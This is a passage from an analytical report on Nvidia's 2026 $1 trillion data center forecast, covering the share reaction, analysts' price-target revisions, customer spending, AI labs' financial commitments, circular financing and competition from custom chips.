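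The size of the surprise alone can't easily explain the March reaction. Nvidia's guidance in February was about 7% above the consensus, and the shares fell sharply afterwards. DePorre found the same margin for the $1 trillion forecast, but the shares rose slightly that day. Worries about customers' spending could explain why good news had stopped helping the shares, but market sentiment was also much better on 16 March, which may account for the difference.

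Nvidia's share moves after earlier GTCs are of limited use as a comparison because the reported figures are for the day after each conference ended. Dow Jones reported gains of just over 3% after the March conferences of 2024 and 2025 and a loss of 2% after the October one. Wallstreetcn compared the two gains with the 1.7% gain of March 2026, but the equivalent day in 2026 was Friday 20 March, when Nvidia lost 3.3% in a falling market.

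### Why one day's price cannot identify the cause

A daily move of 1.7% is ordinary for Nvidia. AlphaQuery's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2026) put the shares' annualised volatility at 35% over the 30 trading days to 20 March. Dividing by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily move of about 2.2%. On 13 of the 37 trading days before 16 March, the shares moved by more than they did that day. An effect of one or two percentage points from the keynote, in either direction, would be impossible to distinguish from normal daily changes in the price.

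Several of the explanations also predict nearly the same price. The shares would barely have moved if investors had expected the forecast, if they had not believed it, or if it had added 4% to the price while worries about 2028 took 4% away.

Looking only at the hours after Huang began speaking removes most of the effect of that day's fall in oil prices, but it does not isolate the effect of the forecast. The same speech introduced the Groq-based systems and racks of stand-alone processors, and investors may have liked some of these announcements more than others. A longer period includes even more news. By 16 April, when Nvidia was 10% above its price before the conference, a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon had just been announced and the Nasdaq had risen for twelve trading days in a row.

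## How did analysts revise their estimates and price targets?

Most analysts kept their price targets for Nvidia unchanged after the $1 trillion forecast. Truist Securities raised its target by 1% and Raymond James by 11%. The average estimate of fiscal 2027 data center revenue rose by only 2% over the next two months. Analysts revised little mainly because their models already came close to $1 trillion before Huang spoke.

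A price target is the share price an analyst expects, usually within 12 months. Analysts also rate each share, normally as Buy, Hold or Sell. Some firms use "Overweight" or "Outperform" to mean roughly the same as Buy.

### Who raised a target and who repeated one

Truist raised its price target on 18 March, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Given New $287.00 Price Target at Truist Financial*, and Raymond James raised its target on 19 March, according to Insider Monkey's *Analysts Nudge Their Nvidia (NVDA) Price Targets Higher After GTC*. Morningstar also raised its fair value, an estimate of what the shares are worth now, which it publishes instead of a price target.

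| Date | Firm and analyst | Rating | Before | After | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Truist (William Stein) | Buy | $283 | $287 | 2027 data center revenue from $439 billion to $468 billion; 2027 earnings per share from $10.12 to $11.48 |
| 19 March | Raymond James (Simon Leopold) | Strong Buy | $291 | $323 | Data center revenue for 2025 to 2027 could approach $1.3 trillion |
| March | Morningstar | Four stars | $240 | $260 | Near-term forecast raised, long-term growth lowered |

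The next table lists firms that did not change their price targets. The last column shows how far each target was above Nvidia's close of $183.22 on the day of the keynote.

| Date | Firm and analyst | Rating | Target | Above the share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 March | Bank of America (Vivek Arya) | Buy | $300 | 64% |
| 16–17 March | Cantor Fitzgerald (C.J. Muse) | Overweight | $300 | 64% |
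| 16–17 March | Wedbush (Dan Ives) | Outperform | $300 | 64% |
| 17 March | Bernstein (Stacy Rasgon) | Outperform | $300 | 64% |
| 17 March | KeyBanc | Overweight | $275 | 50% |
| 16–17 March | JPMorgan (Harlan Sur) | Overweight | $265 | 45% |
| 16–17 March | Wells Fargo | Overweight | $265 | 45% |
| 17 March | Morgan Stanley (Joseph Moore) | Overweight | $260 | 42% |
| 16–17 March | Goldman Sachs (James Schneider) | Buy | $250 | 36% |
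| 16–17 March | Stifel (Ruben Roy) | Buy | $250 | 36% |
| 19 March | UBS (Timothy Arcuri) | Buy | $245 | 34% |
| 18 March | Deutsche Bank | Hold | $220 | 20% |

None of these firms changed its rating. Several analysts were far more enthusiastic in their comments than in their estimates and price targets. Ives called the $1 trillion forecast "a stunner", and Rasgon described the shares as "almost absurdly valued", according to Sherwood News, but both left their targets at $300.

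Reports of two firms' price targets conflict. *Wall Street analysts update Nvidia stock price* listed Bernstein among the firms that raised their targets after GTC. But MarketBeat dated Bernstein's increase, from $275 to $300, to 26 February, and dpa-AFX's *Bernstein belässt Nvidia auf 'Outperform'* (2026) confirmed that the firm left its target unchanged on 17 March. For Rosenblatt Securities, MarketBeat recorded a target of $300 on 17 March, while Insider Monkey reported that the firm "reiterated" $325 on 23 March. Rosenblatt may have raised its target in between, or one of the figures may be wrong.

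### The case for higher estimates

Chris Caso of Wolfe Research called the $1 trillion "more of a floor than a ceiling", as quoted by 24/7 Wall St. He argued that the forecast period had more than 21 months left when Huang gave the figure, and customers were still placing orders for 2027. Analysts who treated the total as final would therefore set their estimates too low.

This is a good argument as long as customers do not cut the demand forecasts included in Huang's total. Moore of Morgan Stanley raised this problem, writing that a chip company's view of demand 24 months ahead deserves "a healthy dose of skepticism". He still found the forecast credible because scarce land and power for data centers forced Nvidia's customers to commit that far ahead. His firm estimated total data center revenue for the three years at about $1.1 trillion, including products outside Huang's figure.

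Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald based his case on the shares' low price relative to earnings. He wrote that the forecast could mean earnings of around $15 a share in calendar 2027, while analysts on average expected $10.69. At about $182, the shares cost 17 times the average estimate but 12 times his. He called the risk "unbelievably favorable" for investors.

The $1 trillion forecast alone would not raise earnings to $15 a share. Nvidia had about 24.3 billion shares, so earning $4.31 a share more than the average estimate would take about $105 billion of extra profit. With a gross margin of 75% and a tax rate of 18%, that would require roughly $170 billion more revenue in 2027 than analysts expected, even if no other costs rose. Huang's forecast was only about $44 billion above the consensus for 2026 and 2027 combined. Muse was presumably counting on large sales of products outside the forecast,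 or on orders that customers had not yet placed. His $300 target did not depend on either, because it was 28 times the average earnings estimate.

Leopold of Raymond James thought that the products excluded from the forecast, Rubin Ultra and the Groq-based systems, could raise data center revenue for 2025 to 2027 to nearly $1.3 trillion. The extra $300 billion is more than Nvidia's total revenue in fiscal 2026, and most of it would have to come in 2027. But Rubin Ultra was due only late in the forecast period and would partly replace Rubin sales. Leopold's figure is therefore better read as an upper limit than as a likely result.

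### Higher near-term estimates, lower long-term ones

Morningstar raised its fair value for Nvidia by 8% while lowering its estimates of long-term growth. A fair value depends on the cash a company will earn over many years, so stronger sales in 2026 and 2027 can outweigh slower growth afterwards. In effect, Morningstar became more confident about the period Huang's forecast covered, and it expected few, if any, of the leading cloud companies to cut AI spending in the next two years.

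Truist's revision follows a similar pattern. Analysts often set a target by multiplying expected earnings per share by an earnings multiple. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA stock forecast*, reported that Truist's earlier target of $283 was 28 times its 2027 earnings estimate of $10.12. After GTC, Stein raised that estimate by 13% to $11.48 but raised the target by only 1% to $287, which is exactly 25 times the new estimate. At the old multiple, the target would have been $321.

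A lower multiple can mean that an analyst expects slower growth after 2027. But Truist had set its multiple of 28 at two below that of similar companies, so a fall in the prices of other chip stocks could have lowered it even if Truist had no new doubts about Nvidia.

Stein now estimates 2027 data center revenue at $468 billion. Huang's forecast implied $469 billion for that year if 2026 revenue matched the consensus, so Stein seems to have accepted it almost in full. But he raised his earnings estimate by the equivalent of about $33 billion in profit, more than the $29 billion he added to data center revenue. He must also have changed other assumptions, perhaps about margins or the number of shares.

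### Cautious and negative notes

Deutsche Bank kept its Hold rating on 18 March, according to the list of ratings published with Motley Fool's *Investors Are Completely Wrong About Nvidia Stock* (2026). It had raised its target from $215 to $220 on 26 February. Nooranne (2026), in *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) Price Target Increased to $220 at Deutsche Bank*, reported that the bank acknowledged Nvidia's strong business while investors debated how long such high growth could last. Mitchell also linked the bank's caution to the shares' valuation and restrictions on sales in China. Even this target was 20% above the share price, so the Hold rating did not mean the bank expected the shares to fall.

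Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research predicted that Nvidia's shares would fall. He had the only Sell rating on the stock in the data provider Koyfin's count, and at the start of December 2025 he repeated a price target of $140, Asianet Newsable reported. That was 24% below the close on the day of the keynote. He objected to what he called "opaque accounting", Nvidia's growing commitments to prepay for cloud computing, and its large investments in other companies. Deals like these can make demand look stronger than it is, because some of the money spent on Nvidia's chips may come from Nvidia itself. Goldberg also expected more competition from Google's AI chips (TPUs).

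*The only analyst on Wall Street who has a ‘sell’ on Nvidia* (Sternlicht, 2025) quoted him in May 2025 as saying that Nvidia had "had a great run, and nothing lasts forever". The company was then worth $3.3 trillion. On the day of the keynote it was worth about a third more, so an investor who had sold on his advice in May had missed a large gain. This does not refute his objections, which were about how long demand would last.

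Dolphin Research's *NVDA GTC* (2026) accepted the forecast but saw little reason for the shares to rise. Dolphin expected $1.15 trillion of data center revenue from 2025 to 2027, well above Huang's figure. It calculated that Nvidia's $4.4 trillion market value was only about 13 times its expected fiscal 2028 profit. It thought this low multiple was understandable because Nvidia sells the equipment that cloud companies buy when they expand, so its sales to them could stop growing even if their spending stayed high. Dolphin argued that Nvidia needed a new source of growth, such as robotics, to earn a higher multiple.

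A rising share price can make analysts cautious even without bad news. On 22 April, for example, Varney and Lam (2026) of the Krause Fund, a student investment fund at the University of Iowa, rated the shares Hold in *NVIDIA Corp (NVDA)*, with a target range of $195 to $215. They expected Nvidia to keep growing but saw limited upside as competition increased. The shares had by then reached $208.21, almost 14% above their close on the day of the keynote.

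### How the consensus moved

According to Otto (2026), Visible Alpha's average estimate of Nvidia's fiscal 2027 data center revenue rose by $6.7 billion, or 2%, from $336.7 billion on 12 March, before the forecast, to $343.4 billion on 14 May. It had risen by $25.7 billion, almost four times as much, between 23 February and 12 March. Nvidia released its quarterly results and its guidance for the next quarter in those earlier weeks, and they evidently changed analysts' estimates far more than Huang's forecast did.

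Otto attributed the latest increase to higher expectations for Blackwell and new revenue from Rubin, which analysts expected to bring in $38.2 billion during the year. Analysts' estimates of data center revenue for the quarter to April rose only slightly, from $72.6 billion after the February results to $72.8 billion in mid-May.

Analysts' earnings estimates also varied widely. Nvidia's share price was about 20 times expected fiscal 2027 earnings on average, but between 15 and 23 times depending on whose estimate was used. Since the share price was the same in each case, the highest estimate must have been about 50% above the lowest.

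Huang's forecast should have mattered more for fiscal 2028, the year it added. Otto's article gives no average for that year, but three articles from the research firm Zacks, all published between Nvidia's February and May results, give expected earnings growth for fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2028. *Can NVIDIA's Data Center Business Sustain Its High Growth Momentum?* put it at 66.9% and 30.7%. *NVIDIA's AI Factory Vision* gave 68.3% and 31.4%, and *NVDA's Blackwell Platform Boosts its Top-Line Growth*, published by late April, gave 69.0% and 32.1%.

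Zacks later put fiscal 2027 earnings at $8.16 a share, a rise of 71.1%, which implies $4.77 for fiscal 2026. Applied to that base, the growth rates in the three articles give between $7.96 and $8.06 for fiscal 2027 and between $10.40 and $10.65 for fiscal 2028. The estimates vary by about 1% for fiscal 2027 and just over 2% for fiscal 2028. Those for fiscal 2028 moved more, but still very little given that Nvidia's forecast had doubled. Throughout this period, analysts expected earnings growth to fall by more than half in fiscal 2028.

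### Why most targets barely moved

Analysts had little to revise because the consensus was already close to $1 trillion. Bank of America's analysts put it at about $970 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *Wall Street Commentary GTC* (2026), so Huang's figure was 3% higher. The bank estimated that analysts had expected about $450 billion when Huang announced the $500 billion forecast in October 2025, which was 11% above expectations. Morningstar raised its fair value by 18% in October and by 8% in March, consistent with this difference.

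Other counts of the consensus differed. Truist cited a consensus of about $950 billion, while Dolphin Research believed brokers' models already exceeded $1 trillion, which would mean the forecast was not a positive surprise.

Many analysts had also just updated their targets. After Nvidia's results on 25 February, Bank of America and Bernstein both raised theirs from $275 to $300, Truist from $275 to $283 and Wedbush from $230 to $300. Those increases already reflected strong expectations for 2027, the year on which Truist and Stifel based their targets. *Nvidia stock fails to rally after Huang's speech but analysts remain bullish* (Roshan, 2026) reported that Stifel's $250 target was 25 times its estimate of Nvidia's 2027 earnings, which implies earnings of $10 a share. A forecast that roughly confirmed that estimate gave Stifel little reason to change its target.

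A larger increase would have required either much higher earnings in 2027 or a higher multiple. Huang's forecast did not imply much higher 2027 earnings, and because it included no figure for 2028, it gave analysts little new evidence for a higher multiple. Bank of America did not raise its target again until May, when it went from $300 to $320, according to a May 13 MarketBeat report. The shares were then trading at about $226.

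### How optimistic are analysts' ratings?

Asianet Newsable reported that on 17 March, 54 of the 57 analysts in Koyfin's count rated Nvidia's shares a buy, two a hold and one a sell. Their average target was $267.54, 46% above the share price. Almost two weeks later, Yahoo Finance's *Bullish Analyst Sentiment Amid NVIDIA (NVDA)'s Growing Dominance in AI* (2026) gave a consensus target of $265 and a potential gain of 58%. The potential gain had grown because the shares had fallen while the target had barely changed. A large gap between target and price can therefore mean that analysts have been slow to react rather than that they have become more confident.

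Finance researchers have long found that brokers' analysts issue many more Buy ratings than Sell ratings and tend to set price targets too high, and Nvidia is an extreme case of this pattern. Common explanations are that brokers want business from the companies they cover, that analysts need access to executives, and that analysts who dislike a company often stop covering it. Sherwood News' *There’s only one Wall Street analyst with a sell rating on Nvidia* observed that analysts "tend to move as a herd", with most of them recommending the same large technology companies.

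The 54 Buy ratings are weak evidence that the $1 trillion forecast was good news, because nearly all of those analysts had already recommended the shares before it. Changes in their estimates are more informative, and those were small.

But optimism about Nvidia had been justified up to then, as the shares had risen by more than 50% in a year. The same analysts who set targets far above the share price had repeatedly underestimated Nvidia's sales. By May 2025 the company had beaten analysts' projections for eight quarters in a row, according to Sternlicht, and it beat them again in the quarter to January 2026.

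## Can Nvidia's customers keep increasing their spending?

The largest cloud companies will probably spend much more in 2027 than in 2026. The AI laboratories that use much of the computing power are a bigger risk. Anthropic, one of the two largest, has committed to spend about $895 billion over the coming years, roughly 13 times its latest quarterly revenue, annualized. Nvidia is also helping some laboratories pay for its products, which makes real demand harder to judge.

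Data center owners record their purchases of Nvidia's systems as capital expenditure. They can pay with cash from their business, borrowed money or money from new investors. Lenders and investors expect a return, so AI services eventually have to earn enough to provide one. Investors who doubt Nvidia's growth think AI revenue may rise too slowly, in which case the money for new data centers will run short. Even if the money lasts, Nvidia's sales could stop growing once its customers' budgets level off, as Dolphin Research had argued.

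### Who buys from Nvidia

Huang put the top five hyperscalers at 60% of the business and all other customers at 40%, according to the keynote transcript that Nvidia published in March. The split was closer to even by August, when Kress reported $49 billion of hyperscale revenue and $40 billion from all other data center customers in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). The figures for the following quarter were $60.1 billion and $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

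The table also includes two quarters of 2025. Their shares are calculated from the yearly growth rates Nvidia reported for each group and the 117% rise in data center revenue given in Axios' *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028*.

| Period | Hyperscalers | Other data center customers |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter to July 2025 | 59% | 41% |
| Quarter to October 2025 | 69% | 31% |
| Huang's statement, March 2026 | 60% | 40% |
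| Quarter to July 2026 | 55% | 45% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 56% | 44% |

The split can change by ten percentage points in a single quarter, so the move from 60% to 55% is weak evidence of a lasting shift. Nvidia's hyperscale category may also include more companies than the five Huang had in mind. Growth over the year to October 2026 is better evidence, since hyperscale revenue rose by about 71% while revenue from the other customers almost tripled.

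Fortune (2026) reported that Kress used this spread of customers to answer fears of an AI bubble, since Nvidia would have other buyers if hyperscalers cut their budgets. But the two groups are less separate than the accounts suggest. Much of the growth outside the hyperscalers came from neoclouds, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and Kress named hyperscalers among the customers renting their capacity. She expected that capacity to reach 8 gigawatts by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier.

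Ordinary companies still buy relatively little from Nvidia directly. Over the year to July, Nvidia sold car companies $8 billion of equipment for their own premises. Financial services, manufacturing and health care together bought another $7 billion. That $15 billion was about 5% of Nvidia's data center revenue in that period. Many more companies rent Nvidia's chips through a cloud company, but Nvidia benefits from their spending only if the cloud company keeps buying chips.

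### The hyperscalers' budgets

In August Kress expected capital expenditure by the five largest hyperscalers to reach nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, a rise of more than 60%. In February the figure for 2026 was almost $700 billion.

Investors seem to have expected less. In its note *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*, Morningstar thought the market was assuming about $1.0 trillion of capital expenditure for 2027, "and perhaps less". Nvidia's hyperscale revenue of $49 billion in the July quarter was about 25% of the hyperscalers' average quarterly spending for 2026. If that share held, $300 billion less capital expenditure would reduce Nvidia's revenue by about $75 billion.

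Kress did not say whether the $1.3 trillion came from the companies' own budgets or how much of it they would have to borrow. Borrowing could grow quickly. Suppose the five companies' operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, exactly covered the $800 billion in 2026. If it grew by 20% to $960 billion in 2027, the companies would need another $340 billion from savings or lenders. Even if it grew by 40%, they would be $180 billion short.

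Some large customers are already taking longer to pay. Nvidia's average wait for payment rose to 60 days in the July quarter, which implies that customers owed it about $63 billion, based on that quarter's sales. Kress attributed the increase to longer payment terms for certain customers with investment-grade credit ratings, whose large orders Nvidia was shipping over several quarters. The longer terms may reflect the size of the orders rather than a shortage of cash, but Nvidia is in effect lending to these customers for longer.

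The best evidence that the spending can continue is the cloud companies' backlog, the value of signed contracts they have not yet fulfilled. Kress put it at more than $2 trillion in August, about as much as the five hyperscalers' expected capital expenditure for 2026 and 2027 combined. She also said their revenue growth was accelerating and their profit margins were widening. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had just agreed to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028.

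Hyperscalers can also earn a return by using AI in their own products. Huang said in March that part of their computing serves their own search engines and recommendation systems, which are moving to large language models. Better recommendations can raise advertising or retail sales, though outsiders cannot easily tell how much of that income comes from AI.

How much do the data centers need to earn? Huang estimated in August that a one-gigawatt data center cost about $60 billion, of which up to $40 billion went to Nvidia. Applied to $2.1 trillion of spending over two years, that split gives $1.4 trillion of Nvidia equipment and $700 billion of buildings, power and other items. If the equipment lasts five years and the rest lasts twenty, the owners must recover about $315 billion a year before paying for electricity, staff or interest. (This assumes that all the spending goes to AI data centers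 with Nvidia's newest systems, so it is only a rough guide.)

The result depends heavily on how long the chips remain useful. With a seven-year life, the annual cost falls to about $235 billion. Huang argued in March that Nvidia's chips stay useful for a long time because they can run many kinds of software, and said that cloud prices for its Ampere chips, first shipped about six years earlier, were rising. That is good evidence that old chips are valuable during a shortage, but weaker evidence about their value once supply catches up.

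### Anthropic's revenue and commitments

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its accounts before a planned stock market listing, and they give the clearest view of a large AI laboratory's finances. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%.

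Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed the decline mainly on the high price of computing power bought on short-term contracts. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes, a form of debt that holders can exchange for shares, so it is a poor measure of whether customers pay enough to cover costs.

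Anthropic's future commitments are a greater concern. It has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments. At the latest quarterly rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. If the $895 billion were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe almost $90 billion a year, about a third more than its current annual revenue.

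Fast growth could make that manageable. If Anthropic spent 60% of its revenue on these commitments, it would need about $150 billion a year in revenue to pay $90 billion. Two more quarters of 47% growth would almost bring it to that level. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Long-term contracts should lower its costs because they replace the expensive short-term computing that caused much of the loss.

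But a long-term contract also prevents the customer from buying less when demand is weak. Anthropic's growth had already slowed sharply, and price reductions and discounts were starting to lower its revenue. Revenue rose by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, and without those reductions and discounts the increase would have been about $600 million, or roughly a tenth, larger.

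Some of this money will go to buildings, electricity and rival chips rather than to Nvidia. The commitments matter to Nvidia mainly because the cloud companies that buy its systems need customers such as Anthropic. A cloud company's backlog will become revenue only if its customers honor their contracts.

### OpenAI and the investors behind the laboratories

OpenAI has existing and planned commitments for about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing, Kress said in August. Nvidia estimated its potential revenue per gigawatt at $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, so the 12 gigawatts could bring Nvidia between $300 billion and $480 billion. The full cost, including buildings and power, could be around $720 billion at Huang's figure of $60 billion per gigawatt. Part of this is only planned, which is a weaker commitment than a signed purchase contract.

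Kress admitted that the leading laboratories were growing faster than "their balance sheets and credit profiles can support". She said they had customers but lacked the credit ratings and long contracts needed to finance data centers on their own.

Venture investors have filled part of the gap. Kress put venture funding for AI at more than $400 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025, and said that startups spend about 70% of it on computing. At that rate, investors rather than the startups' customers would be paying for at least $280 billion of computing. OpenAI and Anthropic together received 43% of all global venture funding in those six months, according to Crunchbase figures cited by CFO Dive.

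A company can reasonably spend investors' money before it has enough revenue, and many successful technology companies did so. But the amounts here are unusually large and depend on a fairly small group of investors' decisions about two laboratories. If those investors became more cautious, the laboratories might have to cut their orders even while their sales were rising.

Cheaper AI models are another threat. On the August call, Timothy Arcuri of UBS said many investors feared that open models, which anyone can download and run, would slow the growth of the big laboratories. Huang answered that nearly all open models run on Nvidia's chips. This is a good answer about total demand, because someone still needs computing power whichever model wins. But a cloud company whose largest tenant could no longer pay would probably order fewer chips for a time.

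### How circular financing works

In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer, which uses it to buy the supplier's products. Suppose Nvidia pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI laboratory. The laboratory uses the money to rent computing power from a cloud company, which then buys $10 billion of Nvidia systems. Nvidia has its $10 billion back and can report it as revenue.

At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia spends $2.5 billion to make the systems. It has in effect exchanged them for shares priced at $10 billion. The sale immediately adds $7.5 billion to gross profit, while the share purchase does not count as an expense. Nvidia would record a loss only if the shares later fell in value.

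If the laboratory succeeds, its shares gain value and it pays for later orders with its own revenue. If it fails, Nvidia loses the $2.5 billion it spent on production, plus the profit it could have made by selling the same systems to someone else. Nvidia's shareholders could lose much more. The $7.5 billion profit is a little over $6 billion after tax, and investors who expected that profit every year might value it at 20 times that, or about $125 billion. This is why circular deals worry investors even when the amounts are small compared with Nvidia's cash.

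Nvidia can also support a sale without handing over any money. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data center campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use, which means Nvidia must pay if the project's backers cannot. In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

The first stage of the campus should have a capacity of 4.25 gigawatts. At $40 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia would sell about $170 billion of products for it, and more whenever OpenAI replaces the chips. The guarantee is about $25 billion per gigawatt, close to the $20 billion that Huang's estimate leaves for everything except Nvidia's products. It therefore seems to cover the site and not the chips, so OpenAI and its partners would still have to raise most of the $170 billion elsewhere.

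### Nvidia's stakes and guarantees

Nvidia's shareholdings in other companies were worth about $99 billion in early September, according to SentiSense's *Nvidia forecasts 70% FY28 revenue growth amid $99 bn AI investments*. They include stakes in the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius. The total overstates how much Nvidia has invested in its customers, because it also includes stakes in Intel, Nokia and the chip design software maker Synopsys, which are not mainly buyers of Nvidia's AI systems. Kress said that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI laboratories.

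Nvidia's data center revenue was about $272 billion in the nine months to October 2026. If Nvidia had invested the whole $50 billion in that period and the laboratories had spent all of it on Nvidia's products, the investments would account for about 18% of that revenue. The true share is probably lower, because Nvidia made some of the investments earlier and the laboratories spend money on many other things.

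Nvidia's maximum exposure on its guarantees was $108.5 billion in August, Gerut (2026) reported in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*. By 25 October it had reached $118 billion, but Nvidia had not yet paid anything, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The exposure rises gradually as builders complete the projects, so $118 billion is the maximum Nvidia could owe, not a current debt.

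The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gave a larger figure and described Nvidia as "something of a central bank" for companies that widen its market. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explained that the total combines more than $7 billion of investments in AI clouds with up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments, including promises to rent capacity. The total probably includes the $105 billion for OpenAI's campus, in which case most of the amount reported as being for neoclouds supports OpenAI alone.

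Bond investors noticed the risk in July, after reports that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion for OpenAI. According to Gerut, Bill Birmingham of the investment firm Rex Financial wrote that the annual cost of five-year insurance against an Nvidia default rose from 0.40% to 0.82% of the amount insured. That is still cheap, so investors did not expect Nvidia to default. The final guarantee was only $105 billion, but Birmingham wrote that the market took the smaller figure as a sign of weaker demand rather than lower risk.

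### Nvidia's defense

Kress acknowledged in August that some people would describe Nvidia's support as circular financing, but she disagreed. She argued that the laboratories had real and fast-growing demand, that the investments were a small part of Nvidia's expected free cash flow, and that outside lenders judged every project for themselves. Nvidia had also arranged for six financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. Huang said his only regret about the laboratories was that he had not invested more and sooner.

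In November, Kress said the OpenAI guarantee would take effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way, Technopolis News reported. She was also interim chief executive by then, because Huang had resigned on 12 November over personal conduct, according to Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026). She said Nvidia would remain selective about further support, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026).

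Kress expected laboratories that rely on Nvidia's financial support to provide roughly a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. Nvidia was then forecasting revenue growth of about 70% for that year. If those laboratories bought nothing and nobody else bought the systems intended for them, growth would be only about 28%.

Nvidia's best reply is that other customers would buy the chips if the laboratories it finances did not. It said that demand was growing by about 100% and that only limited supply held growth to 70%. If current revenue is 100, demand would be 200, supply 170 and sales to those laboratories about 43. Without them, demand would still be about 157, enough for growth of around 57%. On these figures, Nvidia's financing adds little to its sales during a shortage and mostly affects which customers get the chips.

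This reply depends on other customers' plans staying the same. If OpenAI could not pay because of its own mistakes, rivals might gladly take its computing power, but if the cause was lower spending on AI in general, those rivals would want fewer chips too. Kress's argument that the systems are "fungible and durable", so Nvidia could move them to another customer, has the same weakness. Being able to move them protects Nvidia well if one company fails, but much less if the whole market falls.

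### Pressure on the neoclouds

Nvidia supports some neoclouds by guaranteeing part of their rental income, whether or not it needs the capacity. Suppose a data center could earn $1 billion a year in rent and Nvidia guarantees $400 million. Lenders can then rely on that minimum income. If the neocloud finds enough tenants, Nvidia pays nothing and receives a share of the rent above $400 million. Kress said that Nvidia would "get paid twice", first for the hardware and then from the rent.

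If tenants don't come, Nvidia has to pay up to $400 million a year, probably when its chip sales are also falling. The arrangement therefore makes Nvidia's profit vary more between good and bad years.

Investors became more nervous about these companies in October. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell between 15% and 20% in a week, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%, according to Parekh. At 15%, interest on the full $60 billion for a one-gigawatt data center would be $9 billion a year. Dina (2026) reported in *Huang* that Nvidia was in talks to support Firmus, an Australian neocloud, after its attempt to list on the stock market failed. Jensen Huang still described demand for neoclouds as "off the charts".

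Both views of the neoclouds can be true, since they may have plenty of tenants and still be unable to borrow cheaply, particularly when a few tenants provide most of their income. If outside investors withdraw, Nvidia must either provide more support or accept fewer orders from some of its fastest-growing customers.

### Does more computing bring more revenue?

Huang's main answer to these doubts is that computing power pays for itself. In March he said that if OpenAI and Anthropic could get more capacity, "their revenues would go up". In August he went further and said that "compute directly translates into increased revenues" and was already very profitable. If he is right, customers can keep raising their budgets because each new data center helps pay for the next.

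Anthropic's results support the claim about revenue. Its sales rose by $5.4 billion in one quarter while it was paying high prices for extra computing capacity, which it probably would not have bought unless customers were waiting to use it.

The profit results are less encouraging. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and the donation charges, fell from 19% to 15%. Adjusted profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, so each additional dollar of revenue brought in only about 6 cents of adjusted profit. Cheaper long-term capacity may improve this, and one quarter is too short to establish a trend.

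Huang's argument also works best when computing power is scarce. A laboratory that is turning customers away can sell more as soon as it gets more chips. Once it has enough capacity for everyone willing to pay, another data center adds costs but little revenue, unless lower prices or better models attract new demand. Nvidia expected the shortage to last at least until the end of fiscal 2028, so its customers may not reach that point until after the period the $1 trillion forecast covers.

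## Can Nvidia keep its market share, supply and profit margins?

Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall by about three percentage points in the quarter to January 2027 because memory has become much more expensive. On revenue of $130 billion, that would cost it $3.9 billion of gross profit. Its market share looks safe while AI chips are scarce, but large customers that design their own chips could reduce it once supply catches up. Nvidia has secured enough supply to forecast 75% revenue growth in fiscal 2028, but the $390 billion of supply commitments it made to do so could become a burden if demand falls.

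### Custom chips and AMD

At a gross margin of 75%, customers pay Nvidia $4 for every $1 it spends on production. A company that buys tens of billions of dollars of AI equipment a year can therefore save money by designing its own chip and paying a manufacturer to make it, even if the chip is slower than Nvidia's. Google does this with its TPUs and Amazon with Trainium, and both also rent the chips to cloud customers. AMD competes more directly by selling GPUs.

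A custom chip at half the price of Nvidia's would need to do more than two-thirds as much work to be the better buy, because the rest of the data center costs the same with either chip. A one-gigawatt data center costs $60 billion, of which up to $40 billion goes to Nvidia. Halving a $40 billion equipment bill would lower the total to $40 billion, or two-thirds of the original cost.

A customer with limited power and more orders than it can serve has another reason to choose the faster chip, since its revenue depends on how much work it gets from each gigawatt. This helps Nvidia during a shortage, but once there is enough capacity, cost matters more and custom chips become more attractive.

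The AI labs that Nvidia finances also plan to use other chips. On Nvidia's August call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both designing their own chips. OpenAI had just described its chip, Jalapeño, as better than Blackwell.

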